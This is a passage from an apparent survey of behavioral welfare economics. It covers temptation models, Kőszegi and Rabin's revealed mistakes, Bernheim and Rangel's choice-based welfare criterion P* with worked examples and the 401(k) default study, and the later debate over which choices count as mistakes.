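u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)],

where u(x) is the value of x when nothing else is available, v measures how tempting an option is, and the maximum is over everything on the menu. The part in brackets is the cost of self-control. It is zero if she takes the most tempting option.

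Suppose the apple has u = 10 and v = 0, and the candy has u = 6 and v = 5. When both are available, eating the apple gives her 10 − 5 = 5 and eating the candy gives her 6, so she eats the candy. With only the apple, she would get 10. If she can choose the menu in advance, she will therefore remove the candy, and this choice reveals that it tempts her.

The inference relies on the assumption that choosing a menu has no emotional effects of its own. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who would be happier without candy around but would feel weak and humiliated if she had it removed. She always keeps the candy. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, this means she is no worse off with it. Her choices are the same as those of someone who likes candy and isn't tempted by it.

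Later economists have made the model more flexible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that one of its axioms is too restrictive, and Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, allow each further bit of resistance to be harder than the last. Both models still start from preferences over menus, so the case of the humiliated candy lover remains a problem for them.

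We could also look at choices between sets of menus. A diner might choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. But if choosing a dish can cause guilt or anxiety, so can choosing a restaurant. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, prove that however many levels an economist observes, the choices are consistent with any ranking the diner might have of the dishes if someone else did the choosing. The economist can identify the ranking by assuming that the choice at the highest level has no emotional effect, but cannot test that assumption using choices up to that level.

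The problem is most realistic when choices affect other people. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may not mind coming out behind, or they may mind but feel even worse about costing a stranger $15. In the second case, they would be happier if the experimenter gave each person $10 without offering a choice. Kőszegi and Rabin point to a 1989 survey in which people reported being less satisfied with a settlement when the other side got more, even though their own share was the same.

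### What a bet on a coin can reveal

Kőszegi and Rabin do not want economists to give up on choices. If every inference about welfare needs some assumption that choices cannot test, they argue, economists may as well look for assumptions that allow for mistakes. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a method with three steps:

1. Find a setting where people's preferences are obvious, so that their bets reveal what they believe.
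2. Compare those beliefs with the true probabilities.
3. If they differ, look for a theory of the mistake that also explains behavior elsewhere.

The main example, which also appears in Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, is a person who bets on a fair coin. The first bet pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the second pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She takes the first bet if she has seen no flips, but the second if she has just seen three heads in a row. After three tails she makes the opposite error, giving up money to bet on heads.

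Each bet has an even chance of paying $120, and when they don't pay that, the first pays $5 more than the second. So if she prefers more money to less, and the value of money to her doesn't depend on the coin, she would take the second bet only if she thought tails was more likely. She seems to be committing the gambler's fallacy by believing that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

Suppose she bets for fruit. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails in favor of one that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. After three tails, she again accepts less fruit to get oranges if the run ends. When she hasn't seen any earlier flips, she prefers the bets that pay five pieces of fruit.

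Someone who assumed that she was rational might conclude that streaks make her want less fruit. Once we know about the gambler's fallacy, we can infer that she prefers oranges. For example, suppose that an orange is worth 2 to her and an apple 1, and that after three heads she thinks tails has a 75% chance. The two bets are then worth:

- four apples or four oranges: ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 8 = 7
- five oranges or five apples: ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 5 = 6.25

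With the true probabilities, the bets are worth 6 and 7.5, so she picks the worse one. Her choice reveals her taste for oranges even though it gives her a smaller chance of getting them than she thinks.

Knowing her mistake also lets us compare menus. Suppose coin A has just landed heads three times, and she can choose between the two original money bets on it. On a new coin B, she can choose between a bet that pays $120 for heads and $89 for tails and one that pays $84 for heads and $120 for tails. Coin B never pays more than coin A for the same bet and outcome. But she would choose the wrong bet on coin A, which pays $102.50 on average, and the right one on coin B, which pays $104.50 on average. She is better off with coin B, but if she could choose the coin, she might well pick A because it pays more and she thinks she can predict it.

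A similar method can show when people mispredict their own choices. Before someone chooses between an apple and candy, we can ask which snack she would like us to attach a penny to. If she picks the apple for the penny but then eats the candy, she probably misjudged what she would do. It is harder to say whether she would be better off without the candy. If her choices vary from day to day, she may have wanted the penny on the apple to encourage herself to eat it.

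Bets also reveal beliefs less clearly when a person already has something at stake. An investor who owns shares will be poorer if the market falls, and so may value an extra dollar more in that case. A bet on a falling market could then reflect that need for money more than the investor's expectations.

### Any mistake can be redescribed as a taste

An economist can still explain the coin bets without assuming that the bettor is mistaken. Perhaps she knows that the coin is fair but enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. The economist can then reach Kőszegi and Rabin's conclusion about the two coins by adding that she is happier betting on a coin she hasn't watched, or the opposite conclusion by adding that she loves betting on coins that have just had a streak.

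Kőszegi and Rabin show that this is always possible. For any theory of mistakes, there is a theory of perfectly rational behavior with the same choices and the same conclusions about welfare, and another with the same choices and different conclusions. Insisting that people are rational therefore rules out no conclusion about what is good for them. (The 2018 theorem on inferring values from behavior concerns a similar problem.)

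Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the mistake theory because it is psychologically plausible and helps predict and interpret behavior in new settings. A false belief about the coin affects every bet on it, including bets made with oranges instead of money, whereas a taste for betting money on tails would not help us predict those bets.

But usefulness across settings cannot decide the matter alone. In one of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, Fiona sees a coin land heads six times, then gives the prize for tails a weight of 0.55 and the prize for heads a weight of 0.45. She may think that tails has a 55% chance. Or she may know that both chances are 50% but value any prize 10% more than usual if tails comes up and 10% less if heads does. Since 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the two theories predict the same choices for money, fruit or anything else. Yet her bets can be mistakes under the first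 theory and are right for her under the second.

The main reason to reject the second theory is that it is implausible. It can also be checked, for example by asking Fiona how likely tails is. Kőszegi and Rabin welcome such evidence and point out that people's stated beliefs are often easier to observe than the beliefs implied by their choices. If Fiona says that tails is due, there is little reason to explain her choices by an unusual taste.

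Their criteria are less helpful when two kinds of mistake are both plausible. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who expects and wants to give birth without anesthetics but asks for them during labor. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her, or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case holding her to it would have been better. Both theories are familiar and apply in many settings. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behavior that the two theories predict differently, as economists do with any competing theories.

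### Norma and the act of choosing

Bernheim and colleagues use a different kind of evidence. They imagine that Norma must divide money between herself and a friend. She wants all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. She would love someone else to give her everything. But if we offer to do that, she will turn us down because she would feel responsible for accepting.

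Bernheim and colleagues describe Norma with a variation on Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, in which v measures how virtuous an option is instead of how tempting. Suppose she can keep $4 or split it equally, $2 each. Let u be the dollars she gets, and v be 3 for the equal split and 0 for keeping everything. Splitting gives her a utility of 2, and keeping the $4 gives her 4 − 3 = 1, so she splits. If someone else imposed the selfish outcome, her utility would be 4. Her choices depend only on the sum u + v, which is 5 for splitting and 4 for keeping, so we cannot infer from them how much of the sum is u.

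Bernheim and colleagues propose to describe each option by the mental states it produces. Norma's two options become, roughly, "$2 and no guilt" and "$4 and a lot of guilt". If her choices show how much she dislikes guilt, and she reports feeling none when someone else decides, we can infer that she would prefer the imposed $4. The method assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states, though these can include their feelings about other people.

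Bernheim and colleagues object to asking Norma how happy she is, because the wording of the question would determine how much guilt, pride or hunger should count. They use people's choices to set those weights instead.

They tested the method online in 2021 with 2,740 participants. In seven games, participants chose between a more equal and a less equal division of money with a partner. The share who chose the more equal division ranged from 32%, when it meant getting $2 instead of $4 so that the partner got 50 cents, to 83%, when it meant getting $2 instead of $2.50 so that the partner got $2. Participants also saw a computer assign the same divisions. For each outcome, they rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5.

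Happiness and satisfaction were the best predictors of choice, but they didn't fully predict it. With the other ratings held fixed, people were 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option with the highest guilt rating than one with the lowest.

Bernheim and colleagues then converted the ratings into dollars. On their scale, an outcome is worth $3 if it is as good as having the computer give you $3 and your partner nothing. On average, a less equal division was worth $1.03 more when the computer assigned it than when the participant chose it, and a more equal division was worth $0.37 more. The advantage of the more equal division was about $0.80 larger when participants chose for themselves, so a government that copied their choices would overestimate how much they wanted it to impose equality.

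The average participant was still much less selfish than Norma. Choosing $2 each over $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner was worth $4.34 to them, more than the $4 that the selfish outcome was worth when the computer imposed it.

To check that the weights were stable, Bernheim and colleagues estimated them from a separate set of games in which people could pay or be paid to avoid the decision. These weights predicted choices in the original games well, but participants made choices in both sets of games. When the computer decides, there are no choices to compare with the predictions, so we have to assume that guilt and pride matter as much to people then as when they choose. This is more plausible than assuming that the menu has no effect, but Kőszegi and Rabin's result implies that we can't avoid making some assumption of this kind.

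The games that participants could leave also show how choices between menus can mislead. In one, participants could play, which meant either splitting $4 evenly with a partner or keeping it all, or they could take a fixed payment and leave the partner unaware of the game. The payments they accepted imply that playing was worth $4.11 to them, but the ratings imply that it was worth $5.01 when they could not leave. Leaving made people feel worse than simply being given the money, and being able to leave made playing less enjoyable.

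These stakes are small, but a survey that Bernheim and colleagues ran in March 2025 suggests that the act of choosing matters for larger decisions too. They asked 482 people about raising the penalty for early withdrawals of retirement savings from 10% to 30%, to help savers control themselves. 44.0% thought the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, compared with 19.3% if the government imposed it. Part of this gap may arise because people who imagine choosing the penalty also imagine having a reason to want it. But participants also expected to feel much more anger and irritation if the penalty was compulsory, and data on who signs up voluntarily would not include those feelings.

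## Bernheim and Rangel's welfare criterion based on choice (2007–2015)

Kőszegi and Rabin's result is a problem for anyone who uses choices to find out what makes people better off. Between 2007 and 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed avoiding this problem by defining welfare in terms of choice itself. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) defines one option as better for a person than another if she never picks the second when she could have the first.

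Bernheim and Rangel point out that standard welfare economics can be read in two ways. Choices may matter because they reveal a person's true aims, or simply because they are her choices, in which case a utility function is only a convenient summary of what she does. The difference doesn't matter while her choices are consistent. Once they conflict, an economist who takes the first reading has to work out what her true aims were. Bernheim and Rangel take the second reading and try to respect whatever parts of her behavior are consistent.

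Bernheim offers several reasons for giving choices this authority. If someone always picks A over B, and nobody can get her to pick B without misleading, confusing or coercing her, she is probably better off with A. He admits that this presumption rests largely on introspection. He also mentions the libertarian view that people have a right to run their own lives, which would make choices a guide for policy even if they did not promote well-being.

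Norma always splits the money but would be happier if someone else gave her all of it. She is a counterexample to the first argument, since nobody misleads or coerces her. The argument from rights still holds in her case, but only because "better" no longer has to mean "makes her happier". So the proposal replaces Kőszegi and Rabin's question with one we can answer from choices, but it doesn't refute them.

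In return, the analyst no longer needs a psychological theory. The bettor who bets on tails after three heads may believe tails is due or may just enjoy betting on tails, and the criterion gives the same ranking either way. It even applies to someone who has no preferences and chooses by following a checklist.

### Menus, frames and P*

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalized choice situation (X, d). X is the menu and d is the frame, a feature that may change the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare. Examples are the time of the decision, the order of the options, and which option is the default. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation.

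The analyst also selects a welfare-relevant domain G, the choice situations from which to take guidance. G can include everything, or it can leave out some situations, such as those in which the person misunderstood what was on offer. (Economists disagree about when this is justified.)

The unambiguous choice relation P* is then defined as follows:

x P* y if, for every (X, d) in G whose menu contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

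Suppose an Amsterdam worker asks for an apple when choosing a week ahead but takes a chocolate bar when choosing on the day. If the time of choosing is a frame and both choices count, neither snack ranks above the other. But if the worker never takes nuts when an apple is available, whether choosing early or late, the apple ranks above the nuts. We can then recommend replacing nuts with apples without deciding whether to trust the worker's early or late choices.

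### What Bernheim and Rangel proved

An option is a weak optimum on a menu if nothing else on the menu ranks above it under P*. (A strict optimum is a slightly stronger notion that deals with ties.) Anything a person chooses within the domain is a weak optimum on the menu she chose it from, because if she took y when x was available, x cannot rank above y.

P* also has no cycles. The proof assumes that G contains every finite menu in at least one frame and that the person always chooses something. Suppose P* ranked apples above bananas, bananas above pears, and pears above apples. If she were offered all three, she couldn't choose the banana because the apple is available, the pear because the banana is available, or the apple because the pear is available. She would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, so a planner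 who keeps moving someone to a better option never returns them to the option they started with.

However, P* need not be transitive. An apple can rank above a banana, and the banana above candy, without the apple ranking above the candy.

The third result explains why Bernheim and Rangel favor P* over other rules. They say that a criterion overrules choice if it ranks something on a menu above what the person chose from it. Suppose another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not. By the definition of P*, the person chose y in some situation in the domain where x was available, and the other criterion overrules that choice. So a criterion that never overrules choice can rank x above y only if P* does too, which makes P* the most discerning criterion of this kind.

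Because the criterion never overrules a choice inside the domain, no policy can improve on such a choice, and changing only the frame can never count as an improvement. If a cafeteria moves the fruit to the front and a customer switches from cake to an apple, we cannot say that she is better off, because she used to take the cake when the apple was also available. To defend the new layout, we would have to exclude some of her choices from the domain.

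Bernheim and Rangel also extend the classic theorem that competitive markets are efficient to consumers who behave in almost any way. If all choices count, firms maximize profits and there are no ordinary market failures, no feasible alternative to the market outcome is better for everyone under P*. I think this is less reassuring than it sounds. When people's choices conflict a great deal, hardly any alternative is better for them under P*, so market outcomes easily qualify as efficient.

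### Four choices from three snacks

Bernheim and Rangel illustrate P* with a person who chooses from four menus. We can take their options a, b and c to be an apple, a banana and candy:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| apple, banana | apple |
| banana, candy | banana |
| apple, candy | candy |
| apple, banana, candy | apple |

No ranking rationalizes these choices, because the first three form a cycle. But she never takes the banana when the apple is available, so the apple ranks above the banana. She also never takes the candy when the banana is available, so the banana ranks above the candy. The apple and the candy are unranked because she takes the candy from the small tray but the apple from the full one.

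On the full tray, only the apple is an optimum. On the tray with just the apple and the candy, both are optima, even though she takes the candy. Bernheim and Rangel defend counting both as optima with an example based loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. These choices support both the view that leaving with nothing is best for the shopper and the view that the strawberry jam is best and the crowded shelf may have been overwhelming.

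Without the fourth menu, P* would rank the apple above the banana, the banana above the candy and the candy above the apple, and we could not recommend anything from the full tray. The rankings also depend on taking every choice at face value, and someone who thinks the chooser overlooked part of the full tray may interpret the same data differently.

Nishimura (2018) proposes a more cautious rule in *The transitive core*. It ranks x above y only if the person has chosen x over y, every option she has chosen over x has also been chosen over y, and x has been chosen over every option that y has been chosen over. In this example, the rule does not rank the apple above the banana, because she has taken candy over an apple but never over a banana. It does not rank the banana above the candy either, because she has taken the candy over the apple but has never taken the banana over the apple. All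 three snacks stay unranked. This rule doesn't overrule her choices, but we learn less from it than from P*.

### Frame or property of the option?

The criterion depends on which features of a situation belong to the option and which belong to the frame. As with Sen's slices of cake, we could remove every conflict between choices by describing the options in enough detail, but we could not then use the choices as a guide to any new situation.

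To tell whether something is a feature of an option or part of the frame, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. Suppose the planner has to give someone either a red car or a green one. The color is the same whoever decides, so it belongs to the car, and the planner can sensibly ask which car the person would pick. Someone's hunger when eating a snack affects the experience of it, so it belongs to the option, but their hunger when ordering is a condition of choosing, so it is part of the frame.

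The time of choosing is harder to handle. Suppose we reconcile the Amsterdam choices by treating "an apple the worker chose last week" and "an apple the worker chose today" as different goods. If a planner decides, the available goods become "an apple the planner chose last week" and "an apple the planner chose today". The worker has never chosen between those, so the planner can't use the worker's behavior as a guide. Leaving out who chose doesn't help, because the right snack would then depend on when the planner decides. The planner would have to provide the apple when deciding a week ahead and the chocolate when deciding on the day.

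This explains why Bernheim and Rangel tie the line to delegation. They want to advise someone who decides for other people, and that person can use only the features of the options that stay the same when the chooser changes. The rule can still discard useful information. Sen's guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but refuses the last one. Accepting the last apple would not be rude if the host handed it over, so the rudeness depends on who chooses. The number of apples in the bowl therefore counts as a frame, the guest's choices conflict, and P* does not rank having an apple above having none, even though most hosts would realize that the guest wants one.

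Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere. Their theorems hold wherever it falls, although the rankings themselves can change.

### A shopper who is swayed by numbers

Drawing attention to an arbitrary number can affect how much people will pay for something. Psychologists call such a number an anchor. Bernheim and Rangel model a consumer whose choices are consistent for any given anchor but shift when the anchor changes. With a apples and b bananas, the consumer acts as if maximizing

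u(a) + d·v(b),

where the anchor determines d, which lies between a lowest value and a highest one.

Suppose u and v are logarithms, each piece of fruit costs €1 and the shopper has €12. The shopper buys 12d/(1 + d) bananas and spends the rest on apples. If d can be anything from ½ to 2, the shopper buys between four and eight bananas. Every basket in this range is an optimum because the shopper buys it under some anchor, and no other affordable basket is. A basket of eight apples and four bananas ranks above one of ten apples and two bananas because the shopper prefers it at every d, but it is unranked against six of each. If the anchor only moves d between 0.9 and 1.1, the range shrinks to between 5.7 and 6.3 bananas. If the anchor has no effect, the only optimum is six of each.

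The same approach gives a range for the cost of a price rise. Suppose the price of a banana goes from €1 to €2, and a shopper who used to buy five now buys four. The shopper spends €3 more (€8 instead of €5) and gets one banana fewer. If the fifth banana is worth €1.20 under one anchor and €1.80 under another, compensation of more than €4.80 is clearly enough and less than €4.20 is clearly too little. Between those amounts, the choices made under the two anchors conflict.

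In this model P* coincides with the multi-self Pareto criterion, which treats the person under each anchor as a separate self and ranks one option above another only if every self prefers it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the two criteria coincide whenever each menu can occur in each frame and choices within a frame maximize some utility function. They derive the criterion without claiming that a person consists of several selves.

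### A saver who favors the present

That theorem does not apply to choices made at different times, because nobody can choose today what to eat yesterday. Bernheim and Rangel therefore work out P* separately for the kind of person in the Amsterdam snack model, who multiplies the value of everything later by β. Such a person may also discount by a factor δ for each period of delay. On the first day, the value of a plan is

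U₁ = u(c₁) + β[δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …],

where cₜ is consumption on day t and u(0) = 0. Now define a second value in which every extra day of delay brings in another β:

W₁ = u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + …

If all choices count and the person correctly foresees what she will do, one plan ranks above another under P* exactly when the first plan's W₁ exceeds the second plan's U₁.

An example shows where the extra βs come from. Let β be ½ and δ be 1. On Monday a worker can take a treat worth 40 or wait for one worth 100 on Wednesday. She values waiting at 50, so she waits. Now add a treat worth 60 on Tuesday. On Tuesday she would take it, since 60 now beats half of 100. She foresees this on Monday, so waiting is worth only half of 60, or 30, and she takes the 40. The Monday and Wednesday treats were available in both cases, but she chose Wednesday's in the first and Monday's in the second, so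 P* does not rank either above the other.

Economists usually judge such people in one of two other ways. The long-run criterion drops β altogether. The multi-self criterion asks whether Monday's self, Tuesday's self and Wednesday's self all agree, assuming that no self cares about the past. The three approaches compare Monday's treat with 100 on Wednesday as follows:

| Value of Monday's treat | Long-run criterion | Multi-self criterion | P* |
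|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | wait | wait | wait |
| 40 | wait | wait | unranked |
| 60 | wait | unranked | take it |
| 120 | take it | unranked | take it |

When the treat is worth 60, P* and the long-run criterion give opposite rankings. Monday is the first day in the model, and on Monday she always prefers 60 now to 100 later. If she could also have committed herself on Sunday, she would have chosen to wait, and P* would leave the pair unranked. The ranking under P* therefore depends on which day the analyst treats as the first. The multi-self criterion has a different defect, which is that saving everything for the last day always counts as optimal, even for someone with no bias towards the present, because the last self doesn't care how little the earlier selves consumed.

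P* leaves many options unranked when the delay is long. Let β be 0.95, a mild bias, and let each period be a day. A benefit of 100 that arrives in 30 days has a U₁ of 95 but a W₁ of only 21, so it is unranked against any immediate treat worth between 21 and 95. If it arrives in a year, its W₁ is less than a millionth, so P* almost never ranks waiting above an immediate treat. Bernheim and Rangel warn that the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement, unless the analyst excludes some choices.

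### How often real choices conflict

A single exception leaves two options unranked, however many times the person chose the other way. If everyone's choices conflicted constantly, every option would be an optimum and P* would be useless. Several economists, including Rubinstein and Salant, have worried about this. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, checked how much of a ranking P* could produce from two sets of real choices.

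In one experiment, 102 students chose between ways of receiving €48 in installments over nine months. They chose from every menu that could be formed from four plans, then did the same with another four. The choices of 54 students were inconsistent. For these students, P* ranked 80% of the pairs and left 1.32 optimal plans per menu on average, but for 9% of them it ranked half the pairs or fewer.

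The other data covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. All of them violated consistency at least once, but P* ranked 99.2% of the pairs of baskets they had bought. P* contained cycles for 19% of the shoppers, which is possible because the data don't include their choices from every menu.

These figures suggest that ordinary inconsistency does little damage, but the grocery data are a weak test. Two baskets can conflict only if the shopper could have afforded each of them when buying the other, and most pairs don't meet that condition. Also, nobody deliberately varied the frame in either data set, and P* was designed to handle changes of frame.

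### Default contributions to retirement plans

Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k), in which a worker contributes a share of pay and the employer often adds to it. A new employee who does nothing contributes at a default rate, and many do nothing. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) used P* to ask which default is best. They had data on new employees at three companies that had changed their defaults, all of which matched contributions of up to 6% of pay.

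To explain why workers accept the default by the nuisance of filling in a form, Bernheim and colleagues had to assume that avoiding the form was worth more than $3,200 on average to a worker earning $40,000, excluding the 40% who seemed not to mind it at all. That amount is implausibly large, so they considered other explanations, including a bias towards the present, inattention, and anchoring on the default rate.

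For each explanation, they calculated how much income a default was worth to workers. Because this value depends on the frame, P* gives only a lower and an upper bound for it.

If workers are biased towards the present and know it, the bounds are close together, generally within half a percent of income. The best default at all three companies was 6%, the most that the employer would match. The loss from setting it at zero instead depended on whether the analyst used the choices workers would make in advance or those they would make on the spot:

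| Company | Employer match | Loss judged in advance | Loss judged on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 100% | 0.99% of pay | 2.29% of pay |
| Insurance | 50% | 0.32% | 0.61% |
| Food | 50% | 0.54% | 0.98% |

The bounds are close because the workers who reject the default are mostly those who don't mind the paperwork, so the weight we give it makes little difference. If workers could decide in advance whether to reject the default, almost all would reject it, including those who would hate the paperwork when they had to do it. The gap between the bounds would then grow to as much as 4% of pay.

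Defaults can sometimes be compared even when the welfare bounds are far apart. If inattention explains the behavior, the bounds differ by about 9% of income, but they rise and fall together as the default changes, and both are highest when the default is 6%.

Anchoring, in which the default itself changes how much workers want to save, is much more troublesome. With anchoring, if all choices count and rejecting the default costs nothing, every default rate is an optimum in the sense that no other is better for everyone under P*. If the chemicals company made no matching contributions, raising the default from zero to 15% of pay would cost workers 2.35% of income judged by the choices they make when anchored at zero, but benefit them by 2.89% judged by those they make when anchored at the maximum. The two estimates differ by more than 5% of income and have opposite signs.

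Unfortunately, anchoring is also the explanation that Bernheim and colleagues find most plausible. It fits the data slightly better than paperwork costs alone and implies a believable average paperwork cost of $54. The present-bias explanation, which led to clear answers, works with small paperwork costs only if workers value the future a hundredth as much as the present, far below the usual estimates.

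They get a clearer answer by counting only choices made without an anchor, such as those of employees who must pick a rate before they can start work. By this measure, a default of zero costs the average worker at most 0.39% of pay compared with the best default. Because higher contributions also cost employers and the government money, zero becomes the best default for society. This changes the recommended default from 6% to zero. Choosing between the two requires evidence about why workers accept defaults and a decision about which of their choices to count.

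## The dispute over which choices count as mistakes (2003–2026)

An office worker orders an apple for next week, then takes a candy bar when the day comes. If both choices count, P* ranks neither snack above the other. It ranks the apple higher if we ignore her choice on the day, and the candy bar higher if we ignore her earlier order. P* therefore gives little guidance in such cases until someone decides which choices to ignore. Since 2003, economists and philosophers have disagreed about who should decide this and on what grounds.

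### Leaving the choices alone

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would not set aside either choice. They want economists to explain and predict what people choose, because economists can observe choices but not well-being. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, calls their position uncompromising, but a good argument supports it. If an economist calls choosing the candy a mistake, no later choice can refute the claim, because the economist can call that choice a mistake too.

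Their model of temptation fits both choices. If the worker expects to receive only the snack she orders, she orders the apple, since there will be no candy to resist. When the tray arrives with both, the effort of resisting outweighs the apple's advantage, and she takes the candy. She maximizes the same utility function each time, so neither choice is a mistake.

Gul and Pesendorfer do offer a test for policies, which Ferreira quotes in *Which choices merit deference*. Under this test, a policy improves a person's welfare if she would vote for it in the period when it takes effect. Suppose the office votes on banning candy. The worker might support a ban that starts on a day when she isn't tempted, but oppose one that starts when the tray is in front of her. The first ban passes the test and the second fails, but this doesn't show which of her judgments is better.

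### Correcting for bias

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that someone has to influence such choices anyway. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recount Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. The director cannot give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange it to make customers better off, while leaving them free to take anything.

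In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein add that customers should be better off "as judged by themselves". They describe bad decisions as those people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. By this standard, the candy was a mistake if the worker took it only because she couldn't resist. Also in 2008, John Beshears and his coauthors distinguished between the preferences that people's actions reveal and their "normative" preferences, which represent their actual interests. They think the two are likely to differ when people choose between earlier and later benefits, so they would at least suspect that taking the candy was a mistake.

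But complete self-control would let the worker carry out any plan, so we can't infer from it what she would plan. She might refuse the candy, or she might calmly decide to eat it. Sugden (2018), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, complains that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of that phrase.

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, proposes a more cautious rule. Unless evidence shows otherwise, regulators should presume they should respect choices that affect only the chooser, provided the choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. This presumption covers the worker's choice of candy unless a craving counts as a bias, which is the point in dispute.

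### Misunderstanding the options

Bernheim looks for grounds for calling a choice a mistake that don't depend on what an economist thinks people should want. He separates direct judgments, about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about how to get those outcomes. Suppose Norma chooses a box because she remembers that it contains bananas, but it contains pears. Her indirect judgment about what the box contains is mistaken, but her direct judgment about which fruit she prefers is not. Bernheim argues that behavioral economists have found fault only with indirect judgments. An economist who thinks Norma likes chocolate too much merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life.

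For Bernheim, a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

1. The person misunderstands the options or their consequences, even though she has the information to understand them. He calls this characterization failure.
2. She would choose a different available option if she understood them.

He gives the example of American visitors to London who step into the street after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They would wait if they noticed a bus coming. Regret alone doesn't prove a mistake. If Norma opens the box and wishes she had taken the other one, she may have changed her mind, but if she says she forgot about the pears, she has identified a misunderstanding.

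By this definition, the worker probably made no mistake. She knew what the apple and the candy were when she chose them, and giving in to a craving is not in itself a misunderstanding. Both choices therefore count, and the snacks remain unranked.

Bernheim accepts that outcome. He objects to economists who automatically treat the more patient choice as the true one, and wonders whether this view is just "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". One could equally argue, he says, that people overthink their plans and are happier living in the moment.

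Evidence of a mistake could still give us a reason to discard one of the choices. If the worker misjudged how hungry she would be, and would have ordered candy had she known, we should discard her order for the apple. If the sight of the candy made her expect to enjoy it more than she would, we might discard the choice she made on the day. Bernheim and Rangel argue that drugs have this effect on addicts by disrupting the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, but they don't assume that every temptation works this way.

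Bernheim judges nudges by the same standard. Suppose a man who knows little about finance saves nothing, but would save 10% of his income after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. The advertisements teach him nothing about his options. Bernheim would ask how much the man would save after working through the decision with an adviser who explains the consequences but recommends nothing.

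### Stable, reasoned and confirmed choices

Ferreira uses the same snacks to compare three rules for deciding which choices to trust. One is to trust only choices that stay the same in every context, which means using P* without setting anything aside. This avoids overruling the worker but leaves no basis for advising her. It also counts choices that a person has since disowned. Ferreira imagines a diner who used to order pork chops but now orders vegetables because she objects to animal suffering. Her old orders conflict with her new ones, so the rule cannot rank the vegetables higher.

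Another rule is to trust only choices made after reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supports this rule by defining a preference as a judgment about what one has most reason to do, so that an impulsive choice reveals no preference. Ferreira notes that people tend to act on impulse when choosing food to eat at once and to deliberate more when choosing for later, so this rule favors the apple.

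But choosing in advance does not guarantee calm reflection. In Amsterdam, people who ordered when they were probably hungry chose unhealthy snacks more often, even for the following week. Ferreira adds that people have good reasons for many habits they never think about, and that they can regret decisions they considered carefully.

Ferreira would instead ask the worker. A choice counts as confirmed if, when the evaluation is made, she says she would want herself to make it again. If she says a week later that she would want to take the candy in both situations, her order for the apple no longer counts and the candy ranks higher. If she wishes she had kept to the apple, the apple ranks higher. Ferreira argues that respecting people means respecting the choices they want respected, which may not be all the choices they make.

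Ferreira cites a 2012 survey by Benjamin and his coauthors in which 28% of 7,302 pairs of answers showed a difference between what people thought they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose. Ferreira doesn't always rank one option above the other when the two conflict. If a smoker has always chosen to smoke but now wants to quit, Ferreira ranks neither option higher, and would offer her free help quitting without banning cigarettes.

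The weakness of this approach is that it relies on how someone feels on one day. In Ferreira's example, a woman loved the theater last Wednesday but doesn't want to go today because she drank too much last night. A friend who relies on her answer will be right not to invite her today, but may be wrong not to invite her next week. Ferreira suggests giving people information and reminding them of future consequences before asking. That should help, but the approach favors the later point of view over the earlier one without explaining why the later one is better, which is also Bernheim's objection to relying on regret.

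### Is there a rational self underneath?

Infante and colleagues criticize the whole attempt to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. They argue that it treats a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them, but psychologists have found no such agent.

They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but leave his feelings unchanged. He now knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. He could apply a formula for weighing pleasure against health if there were one, but nobody has shown that there is. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he may still feel drawn to whichever food is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by acting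 on that feeling.

If we require a rational person to rank every pair of options, the improved Joe would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit. That ranking would be arbitrary, so it would be no evidence of what the real Joe wants.

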